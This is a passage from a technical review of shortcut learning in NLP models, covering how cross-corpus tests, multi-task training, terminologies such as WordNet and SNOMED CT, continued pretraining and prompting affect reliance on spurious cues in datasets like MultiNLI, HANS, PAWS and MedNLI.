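In Verma's comparison of ISOT with LIAR, a set of fact-checked political statements, three models trained on ISOT had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57 on LIAR, so no threshold would have made them useful. However, ISOT labels articles by publisher, while LIAR labels individual statements by the fact-checkers' verdict. LIAR's statements also average only 18 words, compared with about 415 for ISOT's articles. The result shows that the models hadn't learned to judge whether a statement is true, but it can't show how much of the failure came from style cues.

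In argument mining, some corpora count any claim as an argument, some require a conclusion, and others require evidence or reasoning. Corpora can also differ in which statements they label as claims. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) uses *ClaimFlow* as an outside test, but *ClaimFlow* marks only one to five central claims in each paper. When a model trained to find every claim identifies a minor one, the test counts that correct answer as an error.

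A model can do worse on a new corpus because the texts are different or because the labels follow a different definition. In principle, if both corpora use the same definition, a given text should get the same label in each, so only the difference in texts can cause the failure. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a statistical test based on this distinction. For a model that detects toxic comments, the test compared comments that mention women with the rest. It gave evidence that a different mix of texts had lowered accuracy for some comments (p = 0.00), but none that similar texts had different labels (p = 0.83). The test needs labelled examples from both sources, and failing to find a difference in labelling does not rule one out.

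A more direct approach is to label the same texts under several definitions. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), a competition that follows up the 17-corpus study, did this with 340 tweets from TACO. Each tweet has three labels, one each under the guidelines of TACO, the essay corpus and the presidential-debate corpus. The competitors had training data from ten corpora, including the essays and debates but not TACO. The table shows macro F1 for three of the eight entries.

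| System | Ten known corpora | Tweets, TACO labels | Tweets, essay labels | Tweets, debate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 pipeline | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

RoBERTa scored 0.77 on the essays and 0.76 on the debates, but 0.67 on tweets labelled under either the essay or the debate guidelines. It lost about 0.09 even when the definition was nominally the same, and a further 0.07 under TACO's definition, which it had not trained on. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern with larger losses. Different definitions seem to explain only part of the drop, and exactly how much is uncertain with only 340 tweets.

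The tweets don't seem to be inherently harder, since the system built on GPT-5.2 did better on them than on the essays (0.66) or debates (0.70). The remaining loss probably comes from something the fine-tuned models learned from their training corpora, or failed to learn about tweets. To show that the models learned a shortcut, researchers would still need counterexamples like those in the experiments that alter names or wording.

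Fine-tuning also teaches models things that are not shortcuts. GPT-5.2's lowest score was 0.48, on the earnings calls, where the fine-tuned models scored 0.67. The organisers had no annotation guidelines to supply for the earnings calls, so some of the fine-tuned models' advantage may come from learning that corpus's definition of an argument from the examples.

The competition also suggests that a system can score well in-domain without sacrificing transfer. An entry that used a different model for each dataset scored 0.81 on the known corpora and 0.78 on the tweets. But choosing the model required knowing which dataset each sentence came from, and that information may not be available in everyday use.

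### Estimating outside performance without outside data

All these tests need a second labelled corpus, which many specialist fields lack. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate performance at another hospital from the original data alone:

1. Train and test a model in the usual way, and record its AUC (P_source).
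2. Scramble every example. For text, this means shuffling the words and the letters within each word.
3. Train and test the same kind of model on the scrambled examples, and record its AUC (P_scrambled).
4. Subtract the scrambled model's advantage over chance from the first score:

P_estimate = P_source − (P_scrambled − 0.5)

The method assumes that scrambling destroys the medically meaningful content. If that holds, anything a model can still learn must come from how the hospital collected its data, and should not work at other hospitals.

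One of the team's tests used the text of discharge summaries to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The model scored 0.72 on notes from MIMIC-III and 0.63 on scrambled notes, which is 0.13 above chance (0.5). Subtracting 0.13 from 0.72 gave an estimated score of 0.59 on notes from other hospitals. The model's actual score on notes from Toronto hospitals was 0.58.

The other tests used X-rays, CT scans, heart traces and lung sounds. In eight of the 11 comparisons, the estimate was closer than the in-domain score to the true score on outside data. Ong Ly and colleagues give an average error of four points, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that average. Ignoring direction, the average error is about five points, and for heart traces the estimate was 18 points too low.

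In a further check, the model trained on scrambled MIMIC-III notes scored only 0.51 on scrambled Toronto notes, which supports the assumption that the scrambled cues do not transfer. As with partial-input tests, however, this does not show that the model trained on normal text used the same cues. The drop could have many other causes, since the MIMIC-III notes date from 2001 to 2012 and the Toronto notes from 2020. One accurate estimate for text could also be a coincidence.

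Scrambling preserves some information that may be medically relevant, such as the length of a discharge summary. Patients with complicated illnesses may have longer summaries and a higher risk of readmission. The method would treat this association as bias and make the estimate too low.

The opposite error is more likely for the shortcuts found in NLI corpora. Scrambling the letters of "normal" would prevent the second model from using the word, and it could then score little better than chance. The estimate for a MedNLI model would therefore be close to its in-domain score, even if the model relied heavily on that word.

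## Adding labelled examples from other corpora

Researchers can train on a second labelled corpus as well as test on it. The joint training on 16 argument-mining corpora could not show how outside data affect in-domain performance. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) measured both in-domain accuracy and reliance on a shortcut. It found that outside labels helped mainly by letting the model learn more from the few counterexamples already in the target corpus.

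### Word overlap, HANS and PAWS

In MultiNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is usually entailed, so a model can do well by using a shortcut and answering "entailment" whenever word overlap is high. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced the challenge set HANS, which has 30,000 high-overlap pairs generated from templates. In half of them, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" does not entail "The scientist resigned". A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

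Tu and colleagues also studied paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They trained models on QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs from the website Quora, in which pairs made of the same words are usually paraphrases. The challenge set PAWS has pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

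Pretraining helped much more on HANS than on PAWS. BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 49.9% for the same network without pretraining, and the largest RoBERTa model reached 77.1%. On PAWS, BERT scored 36.1%, lower than the 40.6% it scored without pretraining.

Tu and colleagues traced the success on HANS to counterexamples in the training data. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 are not entailed even though every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. To test whether such pairs mattered, the team ranked the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

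That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs must have had only partial overlap. The removal also strengthened the link between overlap and entailment in the remaining data. The experiment shows that high-overlap, non-entailed pairs matter, but it doesn't show that the 727 strict counterexamples would be enough by themselves.

QQP has only 247 strict counterexamples, and PAWS is also harder to learn than HANS. When trained directly on challenge examples, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with 11,990 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

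Accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data, well after in-domain accuracy had levelled off at about the third. An earlier study reported 53.8% for BERT on HANS, and Tu and colleagues attribute their higher score of 62.5% to longer training. A researcher who stops when the in-domain score levels off may stop before the model has learned from the counterexamples.

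### Multi-task training

There are three common ways to train on several labelled corpora:

- Joint training pools the examples and trains one model with a single classifier.
- Sequential training fine-tunes the model on an outside corpus first and on the target corpus afterwards.
- Multi-task training uses all the corpora at once, with a shared encoder (the part of the model that turns text into numbers) and a separate classifier for each corpus.

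Tu and colleagues used multi-task training. Their objective adds up the losses, which measure how badly the model predicts the labels:

L = Σ_d w_d L_d

Here L_d is the average loss on corpus d, and every weight w_d is 1. Only examples from the target corpus train its classifier, so outside data can affect that classifier only through the shared encoder. Unlike in pooled data, outside examples therefore do not directly weaken a word's link to a label.

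The outside data were SNLI, QQP and PAWS when MultiNLI was the target, and MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS when QQP was the target. The table shows accuracy, with separate results for PAWS pairs based on QQP and those based on Wikipedia.

| Model | Training | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (QQP) | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | target only | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT | multi-task | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
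| RoBERTa | target only | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa | multi-task | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

In paraphrase identification, multi-task training improved the challenge scores by 5 to 10 points without lowering accuracy on QQP. The best PAWS scores were still not far above 50%, so the models remained unreliable on such pairs.

The NLI results are weaker. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 0.8 points for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa, more than the usual variation between runs, although Tu and colleagues describe in-domain performance as unharmed. RoBERTa did not improve on HANS, and neither did its larger version (77.1% before and 75.7% after).

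BERT's 5.7-point gain on HANS is also less certain than it looks, because the paper gives the standard deviation of BERT's single-task score as 3.4 in one table and 0.2 in another. The larger figure better fits the variation in the separate HANS categories, and if it is correct, the gain would not be significant at the reported 0.001 level.

To find the source of the gain on PAWS, the team removed small sets of examples and retrained BERT with the multi-task method.

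| Removed before training | PAWS (QQP) accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
| 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random pairs from MultiNLI | 45.0 |

Removing 228 pairs, or 0.06% of QQP, took away most of multi-task training's advantage over single-task training, while accuracy on QQP stayed at 91.3%. The counterexamples in the outside corpus hardly mattered. But the comparison lacks a single-task model trained without those QQP pairs. That model might score below 36.1%, and if so, multi-task training would help more without counterexamples than it appears to here.

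The HANS results by category are consistent with this. About 85% of MultiNLI's 727 counterexamples belong to the category in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, and BERT's accuracy in that category rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy rose by less than three percentage points in the other two categories, where the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch or a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

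SNLI was the outside corpus most similar to MultiNLI, with the same task and labels, but leaving it out lowered BERT's HANS score by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.0 for QQP and 3.6 for PAWS. These differences are too close to the variation between runs to rank the corpora firmly, but they give no reason to choose outside data by similarity or size alone.

### From 400,000 examples to a few thousand

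A small corpus may have too few counterexamples for this method to work. If counterexamples were as common as in MultiNLI, a corpus the size of MedNLI's training set would have about 21, and a corpus of 2,000 pairs would have about four. At QQP's rate, the two corpora would have eight and one, respectively.

Multi-task training is more promising for shortcuts with many exceptions, such as the "Everything Is Fine" pattern in MedNLI, than for those with almost none. About one in six of the pairs that fit this pattern are counterexamples, or roughly 120 in the whole corpus.

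In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question, with answers such as "yes", "maybe" and "no", to test RoBERTa's largest version before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on 16 to 512 examples per label.

| Examples per label | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | QQP F1 | PAWS F1 |
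|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| 512 | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |

In-domain performance rose sharply while performance on the challenge sets fell. On the HANS category that rearranges words, median accuracy on non-entailed pairs dropped below 10%. The same version of RoBERTa had scored 77.1% on HANS after Tu and colleagues trained it on all of MultiNLI. The training methods differ, but Utama and colleagues got the same result when they changed the number of passes through the data, which suggests that the shortage of examples was the cause.

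This decline isn't inevitable. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning on a few examples can produce good results on challenge sets.

Newer models can still learn the shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on a small subset of MultiNLI. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MultiNLI but 39.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8% and 45.1%. Both models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Gao and colleagues tested written guidance about the task as the remedy, so their study does not show whether outside labelled data would help.

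Guidance on how to combine corpora comes mostly from in-domain scores. *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) compared methods on nine language tasks using a compact version of RoBERTa. Multi-task training with one outside corpus generally beat sequential training when the target corpus was the smaller of the two, and generally lost when it was the larger. This rule held in 49 of the 53 cases with a significant difference. Three of the four exceptions had MRPC, a small paraphrase corpus, as the target.

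Multi-task training on all nine corpora at once was usually the worst option, averaging 73.3, compared with 77.3 for multi-task training in pairs and 75.8 for sequential training. The choice of partner also made a large difference. On the small NLI corpus RTE, training in pairs averaged 66.0, while the best partner and method reached 76.0. But a researcher can't know the best partner in advance, and these scores don't measure reliance on shortcuts.

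The weights in the multi-task objective also need more care when the target corpus is small. If each corpus's average loss has equal weight, 1,000 clinical pairs count as much as 549,000 SNLI pairs, and the model may memorise the clinical pairs. If training instead draws examples in proportion to corpus size, the clinical pairs make up less than 0.2% of the training examples. Tu and colleagues found that changing the weights made little difference, but both of their target corpora had over 360,000 examples.

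### Causal relation extraction

Causal relation extraction means finding statements that one thing caused another and marking the cause and the effect. It is a useful specialist case because its corpora are often small, come from different fields and follow different definitions. A likely shortcut is to rely on markers such as "caused" and "due to".

Anuyah, Vanschaik and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Causal Relation Extraction Transfer*, trained a BioBERT-based model to label each word as part of a cause, part of an effect or neither. They compared training on 70% of a target corpus with training a single classifier jointly on that 70% and five other corpora.

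| Target corpus | Sentences | F1, target only | F1, with the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalTimeBank (news) | 298 | 0.719 | 0.747 |
| SemEval (general) | 1,003 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| FinCausal (finance) | 1,719 | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| CauseNet, sentences with "cause" | 5,000 | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| CauseNet, other markers | 5,000 | 0.877 | 0.886 |
| MedCaus (mostly medical) | 8,682 | 0.985 | 0.995 |

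In-domain scores rose for all six corpora, but the measure is lenient because it credits a whole noun phrase if the model marks any word in it. On FinCausal, the model trained only on the target corpus scored 0.844 by this measure but 0.596 by ordinary F1. The study gives no ordinary F1 scores for the models trained with the added corpora.

The lenient measure may also favour models that mark long passages. Training on FinCausal alone, where the average cause is 24 words, gave 0.809 on CausalTimeBank. Training on either CauseNet sample, where causes average less than two words, gave about 0.5 or less. Training on MedCaus alone gave the best result on CausalTimeBank, 0.847, so the full mixture, at 0.747, was a poor choice for that target. The test set has only about 90 sentences, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

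For most targets, scores stopped improving after about 3,500 MedCaus sentences. The type of sentence mattered more than the number. Training on sentences with explicit causal markers worked better for CauseNet, whose sentences were found using such markers. Training on sentences without them worked better for CausalTimeBank, where more than half the relations are implicit.

Anuyah and colleagues recognise that a model trained on CauseNet might learn only the templates the dataset's creators used. But they did not test whether adding other corpora made a model rely less on markers. A model could even score higher on CauseNet by using the dataset's markers more effectively.

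In *UniCausal*, Tan, Zuo and Ng (2022) fine-tuned BERT to decide whether a passage contains a causal relation, first on each of six corpora separately and then on all six together. Training on all six often lowered in-domain F1 for the causal class.

| Target corpus | Training passages | F1, target only | F1, all six corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltLex | 577 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| BECAUSE | 899 | 90.8 | 79.8 |
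| CausalTimeBank | 1,885 | 63.7 | 51.6 |
| EventStoryLine | 2,000 | 81.2 | 71.5 |
| SemEval | 7,975 | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) | 33,818 | 70.3 | 69.3 |

Only AltLex improved. CausalTimeBank lost 12 points here, although it had gained almost three in the study by Anuyah and colleagues. One reason may be that whether a passage counts as causal depends heavily on each corpus's definition, and PDTB supplied 72% of the pooled passages. The drop on BECAUSE is less informative, since its test set has only 51 passages and a model that labels every passage causal would score 89.1.

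Tan and colleagues marked two phrases in each text and asked a model whether the first caused the second. In this setup, joint training changed F1 by about one point or less on four of five corpora and raised it by four points on AltLex. Marking the phrases makes the question more specific, and it may also reveal which corpus a text comes from, since some corpora mark single words and others whole clauses. A model could then follow each corpus's definition of causation, but it could also keep using each corpus's shortcuts.

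Adding about 50,000 CauseNet examples to this second task raised F1 only on CausalTimeBank (from 73.9 to 77.1) and AltLex (from 84.8 to 85.0). Tan and colleagues describe both as relatively rule-based or template-based. The gains may therefore come from templates that the corpora share, but the study has no counterexamples to test this.

Differences in definition also affected Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal News Corpus*, a study of 3,559 sentences from news about protests. BERT scored an F1 of 81.2 after training on the corpus itself. When the team trained it only on outside corpora, the results were much lower:

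| Training corpus | F1 on the Causal News Corpus |
|---|---|
| PDTB | 55.4 |
| PDTB, equal numbers of causal and non-causal examples | 64.5 |
| CausalTimeBank | 27.4 |
| CausalTimeBank, equal numbers | 64.1 |

Answering "causal" every time would score 72.3, though the models trained on outside data distinguished the classes better than chance. Balancing the labels more than doubled the score for CausalTimeBank, so label proportions caused much of its initial failure. A further problem with PDTB is that it marks causal relations only between clauses, so it does not count "Speculation about Coniston has caused the stock to rebound" as causal. Such sentences could teach a model to ignore the word "caused", but because of a labelling rule that is wrong for the target corpus.

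The team trained models on the Causal News Corpus before training them on one of two other corpora. This raised F1 from 74.5 to 75.2 on PDTB and from 83.4 to 84.7 on a balanced sample of 636 CausalTimeBank examples. The sequentially trained models apparently made fewer passes through the target data than the models they were compared with, so the gains may not come only from the extra labels. The team did not add outside examples to the Causal News Corpus's own training data or test for shortcuts.

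More recent work still leaves this gap. In *PubMedCausal*, Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 15,000 short passages from medical abstracts, half of their corpus, and tested them on smaller corpora. These passages replaced the smaller corpora's own training data instead of adding to it. BERT's F1 rose from 0.353 to 0.556 on BioCause, a corpus of articles about infectious disease, but PubMedBERT's fell from 0.299 to 0.144 on CRED, a corpus of gene-disease relations. Each result comes from a single run.

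They also report that, within their own corpus, PubMedBERT detected 84.4% of causal passages with at least one explicit marker and 49.6% of those with none. The gap could mean that the model relies on markers, but implicit relations are also harder to recognise. Non-causal passages that contain words such as "caused" would provide a better test. If adding outside labels made a model call fewer of those passages causal, without lowering its in-domain score, that would be direct evidence that it relied less on the shortcut.

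## Adding terminologies, unlabelled text and general-purpose models

Terminologies and unlabelled text have no task labels, so they cannot weaken the link between a word and a label. They might still make the intended rule easier to learn, for instance by supplying the fact that pneumonia is a lung disease. Another option is to prompt a general-purpose model to do the task, without training on the small corpus.

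### Outside resources for MedNLI

Romanov and Shivade released MedNLI in 2018 and tested several kinds of outside resource on it, so the resources can be compared directly on one small corpus. They used three neural networks that predate BERT. BOW adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence. InferSent reads the words in order and condenses each sentence into one vector, and ESIM also compares the two sentences word by word. With MedNLI as the only labelled data, and with word vectors from general web text, BOW scored 70.2% on the test pairs, InferSent 73.5% and ESIM 73.1%. The table shows how many points each change to this setup added or removed.

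| Change | BOW | InferSent | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NLI pairs, best of 12 combinations | +2.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Word vectors from Wikipedia | −3.5 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| Word vectors from medical abstracts | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Word vectors from MIMIC-III notes | +1.1 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Wikipedia vectors, trained further on MIMIC-III notes | +0.1 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Retrofitting to a medical terminology | −1.7 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
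| Attention guided by the terminology | n/a | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The gains from general NLI pairs are probably overestimates, because each is based on the best test score across six source corpora and two training methods. A gain of 0.3 points is also only about four of the 1,422 test pairs. SNLI, the largest source corpus, lowered the scores of InferSent and ESIM with both training methods.

Models trained on general NLI pairs but not on MedNLI scored only 44% to 52% on MedNLI. Herlihy and Rudinger's classifier, trained on MedNLI's hypotheses alone, scored 62.6%. Unfamiliar medical vocabulary explains part of this gap, but the comparison also shows how much a model can gain from the clinicians' writing habits.

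Clinical notes were the most useful resource. Vectors trained on MIMIC-III notes worked better than vectors trained on medical abstracts for all three models, although the abstracts contained almost three times as much text. MedNLI's premises come from MIMIC-III, so the notes have the same abbreviations, misspellings and phrasing, and they are less independent of MedNLI than any of the other resources.

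Romanov and Shivade did not test whether any of these gains came from MedNLI's annotation artifacts. Better clinical vectors could even strengthen a shortcut. If "unremarkable" and "normal" have similar vectors, a model can extend the rule "normal finding, therefore contradiction" to hypotheses that use the rarer word.

But the models did not follow that rule consistently. In one test pair, the premise reports an abnormal heart trace and the hypothesis is "Patient has a normal EKG". Most of the models answered "neutral", although the rule would have given the correct answer, "contradiction".

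### Retrofitting and terminology-guided attention

Retrofitting changes word vectors so that related terms have similar ones. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. Start with word vectors learned from text.
2. Find the terms that the terminology links directly to each word.
3. Move each word's vector halfway from its original position towards the average of its linked terms.
4. Repeat until the vectors stop moving.

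The result satisfies

qᵢ = ½ (oᵢ + average of qⱼ over the linked terms j)

where oᵢ is the original vector of word i and qᵢ is the new one. Two terms linked only to each other end up a third as far apart as they began. SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology that Romanov and Shivade used, links "lung consolidation" to "pneumonia", so retrofitting would pull their vectors together.

Romanov and Shivade suggest two reasons why retrofitting lowered accuracy. Many links in a medical terminology are not between synonyms, and few MedNLI pairs contain directly linked concepts. Neither fully explains the result, because retrofitting with ordinary English word lists also lowered InferSent's accuracy on general fiction. A simpler explanation is that NLI often depends on differences between related terms. Having pneumonia entails having a lung disease, but not the reverse. Moving the vectors for the two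 terms closer together makes this difference harder to detect.

Terminology-guided attention leaves the word vectors alone. Attention is a mechanism that lets a network give some words more weight than others while it processes a given word. Here, the terminology sets the weights:

1. A program called MetaMap identifies medical concepts in the premise and hypothesis.
2. For each pair of words, one from each sentence, the system finds the shortest path between their concepts in SNOMED CT.
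3. The path lengths determine how much weight each word gives to the words in the other sentence.
4. For each word, the system computes a weighted sum of the related words in the other sentence.
5. The network receives these sums along with the original words.

If the premise is "The patient has pneumonia" and the hypothesis is "The patient has a lung disease", the network would give extra weight to "lung" while processing "pneumonia".

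With vectors from MIMIC-III, this method added 0.2 points for InferSent and 0.3 for ESIM. About 60% of the gains were on neutral pairs, most of which the models had previously labelled as entailment. The hypothesis-only classifier also often confused these two labels, so this would be a useful correction, but the gains are too small to rely on.

One limitation of the method is that path length measures how closely two concepts are related, but not how. The network learns that "pneumonia" and "lung" are closely related, but it must still determine whether one statement follows from the other.

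### Word relations and adversarial examples

Giving the model the type of relation between words seems to help more. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) added relations from WordNet, a database of English words, to ESIM: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms, and words with the same parent category. For example, "wheat" and "corn" share the parent category "cereal", which helps the model infer that a person in a wheat field is not in a corn field.

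With about 4,000 training pairs from SNLI, WordNet raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6%. With all of SNLI, it added only 0.6 points. In the small sample, using WordNet only to guide attention raised accuracy to 66.6%, while using its relation types when comparing words raised it to 70.3%. With more data, only the relation types gave a significant gain. This may partly explain why guided attention helped so little on MedNLI.

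These are in-domain scores, but Chen and colleagues also tested on an adversarial set that other researchers had built from SNLI premises. Each hypothesis repeats its premise with one word or phrase replaced, so a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly predict entailment when the replacement creates a contradiction.

*Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Li and Sethy, 2019) tested a simpler method on the same set. Models such as BERT have several attention heads, each of which calculates its own attention weights. Li and Sethy assigned one WordNet relation to each of five heads and added a constant b to a head's attention score for any two words with that relation. At b = 10, this multiplies the pair's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The head therefore attends almost entirely to related words whenever there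 are any.

The table shows accuracy after training on SNLI. The small Transformer is a network of the same general type as BERT, but without pretraining.

| Model | WordNet | SNLI test set | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (Chen and colleagues) | no | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| ESIM (Chen and colleagues) | yes | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| Small Transformer (Li and Sethy) | no | 87.2 | 54.1 |
| Small Transformer (Li and Sethy) | yes | 88.5 | 79.4 |
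| BERT (Li and Sethy) | no | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| BERT (Li and Sethy) | yes | 90.1 | 94.1 |

The adversarial gains were large, and in-domain accuracy barely changed. However, 7,164 of the 8,193 adversarial pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, which only the two BERT models beat.

In Li and Sethy's best-tuned small Transformers, adding WordNet raised the share of contradictions found from 41% to 80%, while the share of entailments found fell only from 98% to 92%. A general shift towards answering "contradiction" therefore does not explain the whole gain.

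A bigger limitation is that the resource closely matches the test. The adversarial set was made by replacing words with synonyms, antonyms and other related words, which are the relations that WordNet supplies. A fixed rule that looks up the two words in WordNet scores about 86% without any training. The gains show that a model can use word relations when it has them, but they provide little evidence about negation words or other cues in the hypothesis.

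Pretraining made WordNet much less important. BERT without WordNet did better than the smaller models that used it. When the training data also included MultiNLI, adding WordNet raised BERT's adversarial score by only 0.7 points.

Adding the relations after training did not work. Li and Sethy compared four arrangements for the small Transformer:

| WordNet during training | WordNet during testing | SNLI test set | Adversarial set |
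|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 88.5 | 81.3 |
| yes | no | 79.6 | 57.2 |
| no | no | 87.4 | 48.2 |
| no | yes | 84.6 | 51.0 |

Supplying WordNet only during testing gained 2.8 points on the adversarial set but lost 2.8 on SNLI. A hospital could therefore expect little benefit from adding a terminology to a model it had already trained. The second row also suggests that a model trained with a terminology may do badly on terms the terminology lacks.

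Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) used a broader set of tests in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* Their base model combined part of ESIM with BERT's word representations. They either added phrases from COMET, a model that generates everyday facts, or used ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, to guide attention. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately. The overlap and negation tests add a phrase that should not change the answer.

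| Model | In-domain accuracy | Word overlap | Negation | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.2 | 55.5 | 52.0 | 37.9 |
| With COMET | 89.0 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 34.5 |
| With ConceptNet | 89.0 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 32.5 |
| With both | 89.1 | 51.3 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-2 | 89.7 | 64.1 | 42.8 | 54.8 |

The in-domain scores are almost identical, but the results on the other tests vary widely. GPT-2 was 8.6 points better than the base model on word overlap and 9.2 points worse on negation. ConceptNet had smaller effects in the opposite directions. A resource can apparently make a model less sensitive to one misleading cue but more sensitive to another, so testing for a single shortcut is not enough.

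### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a pretrained model on more unlabelled text before fine-tuning. The model usually predicts missing or upcoming words, as in its original pretraining. BioBERT, which was trained this way, improved much more on new concepts than on memorised names. This is some of the better evidence that unlabelled text can reduce dependence on a small corpus, although testing on new names measures generalisation and does not directly test for a shortcut.

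The training task also matters. Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, tested whether training models to restore punctuation teaches them about sentence structure. This seemed plausible because punctuation often marks phrase boundaries, and an earlier study had reported benefits for one model, T5.

Researchers removed capital letters and eight punctuation marks from about 300,000 financial news articles and trained T5, GPT-2 and BERT to restore them. They then fine-tuned the original and retrained models on 17 datasets for tasks including named entity recognition, relation extraction and natural language inference.

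The models got 10 to 16 points better at restoring punctuation. But only 9 of the 51 combinations of model and dataset improved, and only two of those improvements were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. More than 20 of the declines were significant, including a 6-point drop for BERT on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained T5 on the same articles with an ordinary language-modelling task, and the results were worse. F1 on the biomedical corpus GENIA fell from 77.7 to 66.8 after one pass through the articles and to 48.4 after ten. Each control result comes from a single run, but the size of the drop suggests that further training on unrelated text can damage what a model has already learned, so punctuation may not have been the main problem.

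The study did not test for shortcuts, and all its models had fewer than a billion parameters. None of the tasks was about financial news, so the study also does not show that text from the target domain would do harm.

Medical versions of large language models are a newer form of the same idea, though their additional training often includes medical questions and answers as well as plain text. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared three of them with their general-purpose counterparts. Without fine-tuning, the medical versions' F1 scores ranged from 0.018 higher to 0.137 lower than those of their counterparts. After fine-tuning, no average difference exceeded 0.01.

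*BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, likewise found that most medical models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts. It suggests that some had been trained too heavily on medical question datasets. Scores in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, fit this explanation. On a sample of only 75 English medical exam questions from MedQA, Google's MedGemma scored 85.3% and the general-purpose Gemma 3 scored 65.3%. Skill at exam questions does not seem to carry over reliably to clinical notes.

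### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A model that never trains on a small corpus cannot learn peculiarities from it. In the depression interviews, for example, models not trained on the interviews got little from the interviewer's prompts. But such a model can still use cues it learned elsewhere, and it may do worse on the corpus than a fine-tuned model.

How much in-domain performance is lost by prompting a general-purpose model instead of fine-tuning one varies by task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that fine-tuned models tend to perform better when there are enough labelled examples, but that fine-tuning on only a few is unstable. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the three best prompted systems averaged zero to about two points below models fine-tuned on the same corpora,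 though they were far better on some datasets and far worse on others.

Fine-tuning helps more when the labels follow detailed or unusual guidelines. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but did worse on genre and topic, where annotators followed specific definitions. Similarly, in the argument-mining competition, fine-tuned RoBERTa beat the GPT-5.2 system on the known corpora but not on the unfamiliar tweets.

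On MedNLI, prompted models no longer seem to score much lower than models trained on the task. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports English scores of 88.4% for GPT-5-mini and 88.0% for GPT-4.1 without any solved examples. The best single result from Romanov and Shivade's trained networks was 76.6%, though a current model fine-tuned on MedNLI would be a fairer comparison. A high score on ordinary test pairs also does not show how a model reached its answers.

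Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for shortcuts more directly. They gave eight prompted models NLI pairs from which they had removed certain kinds of words. To compare models, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that remained:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_intact − c)

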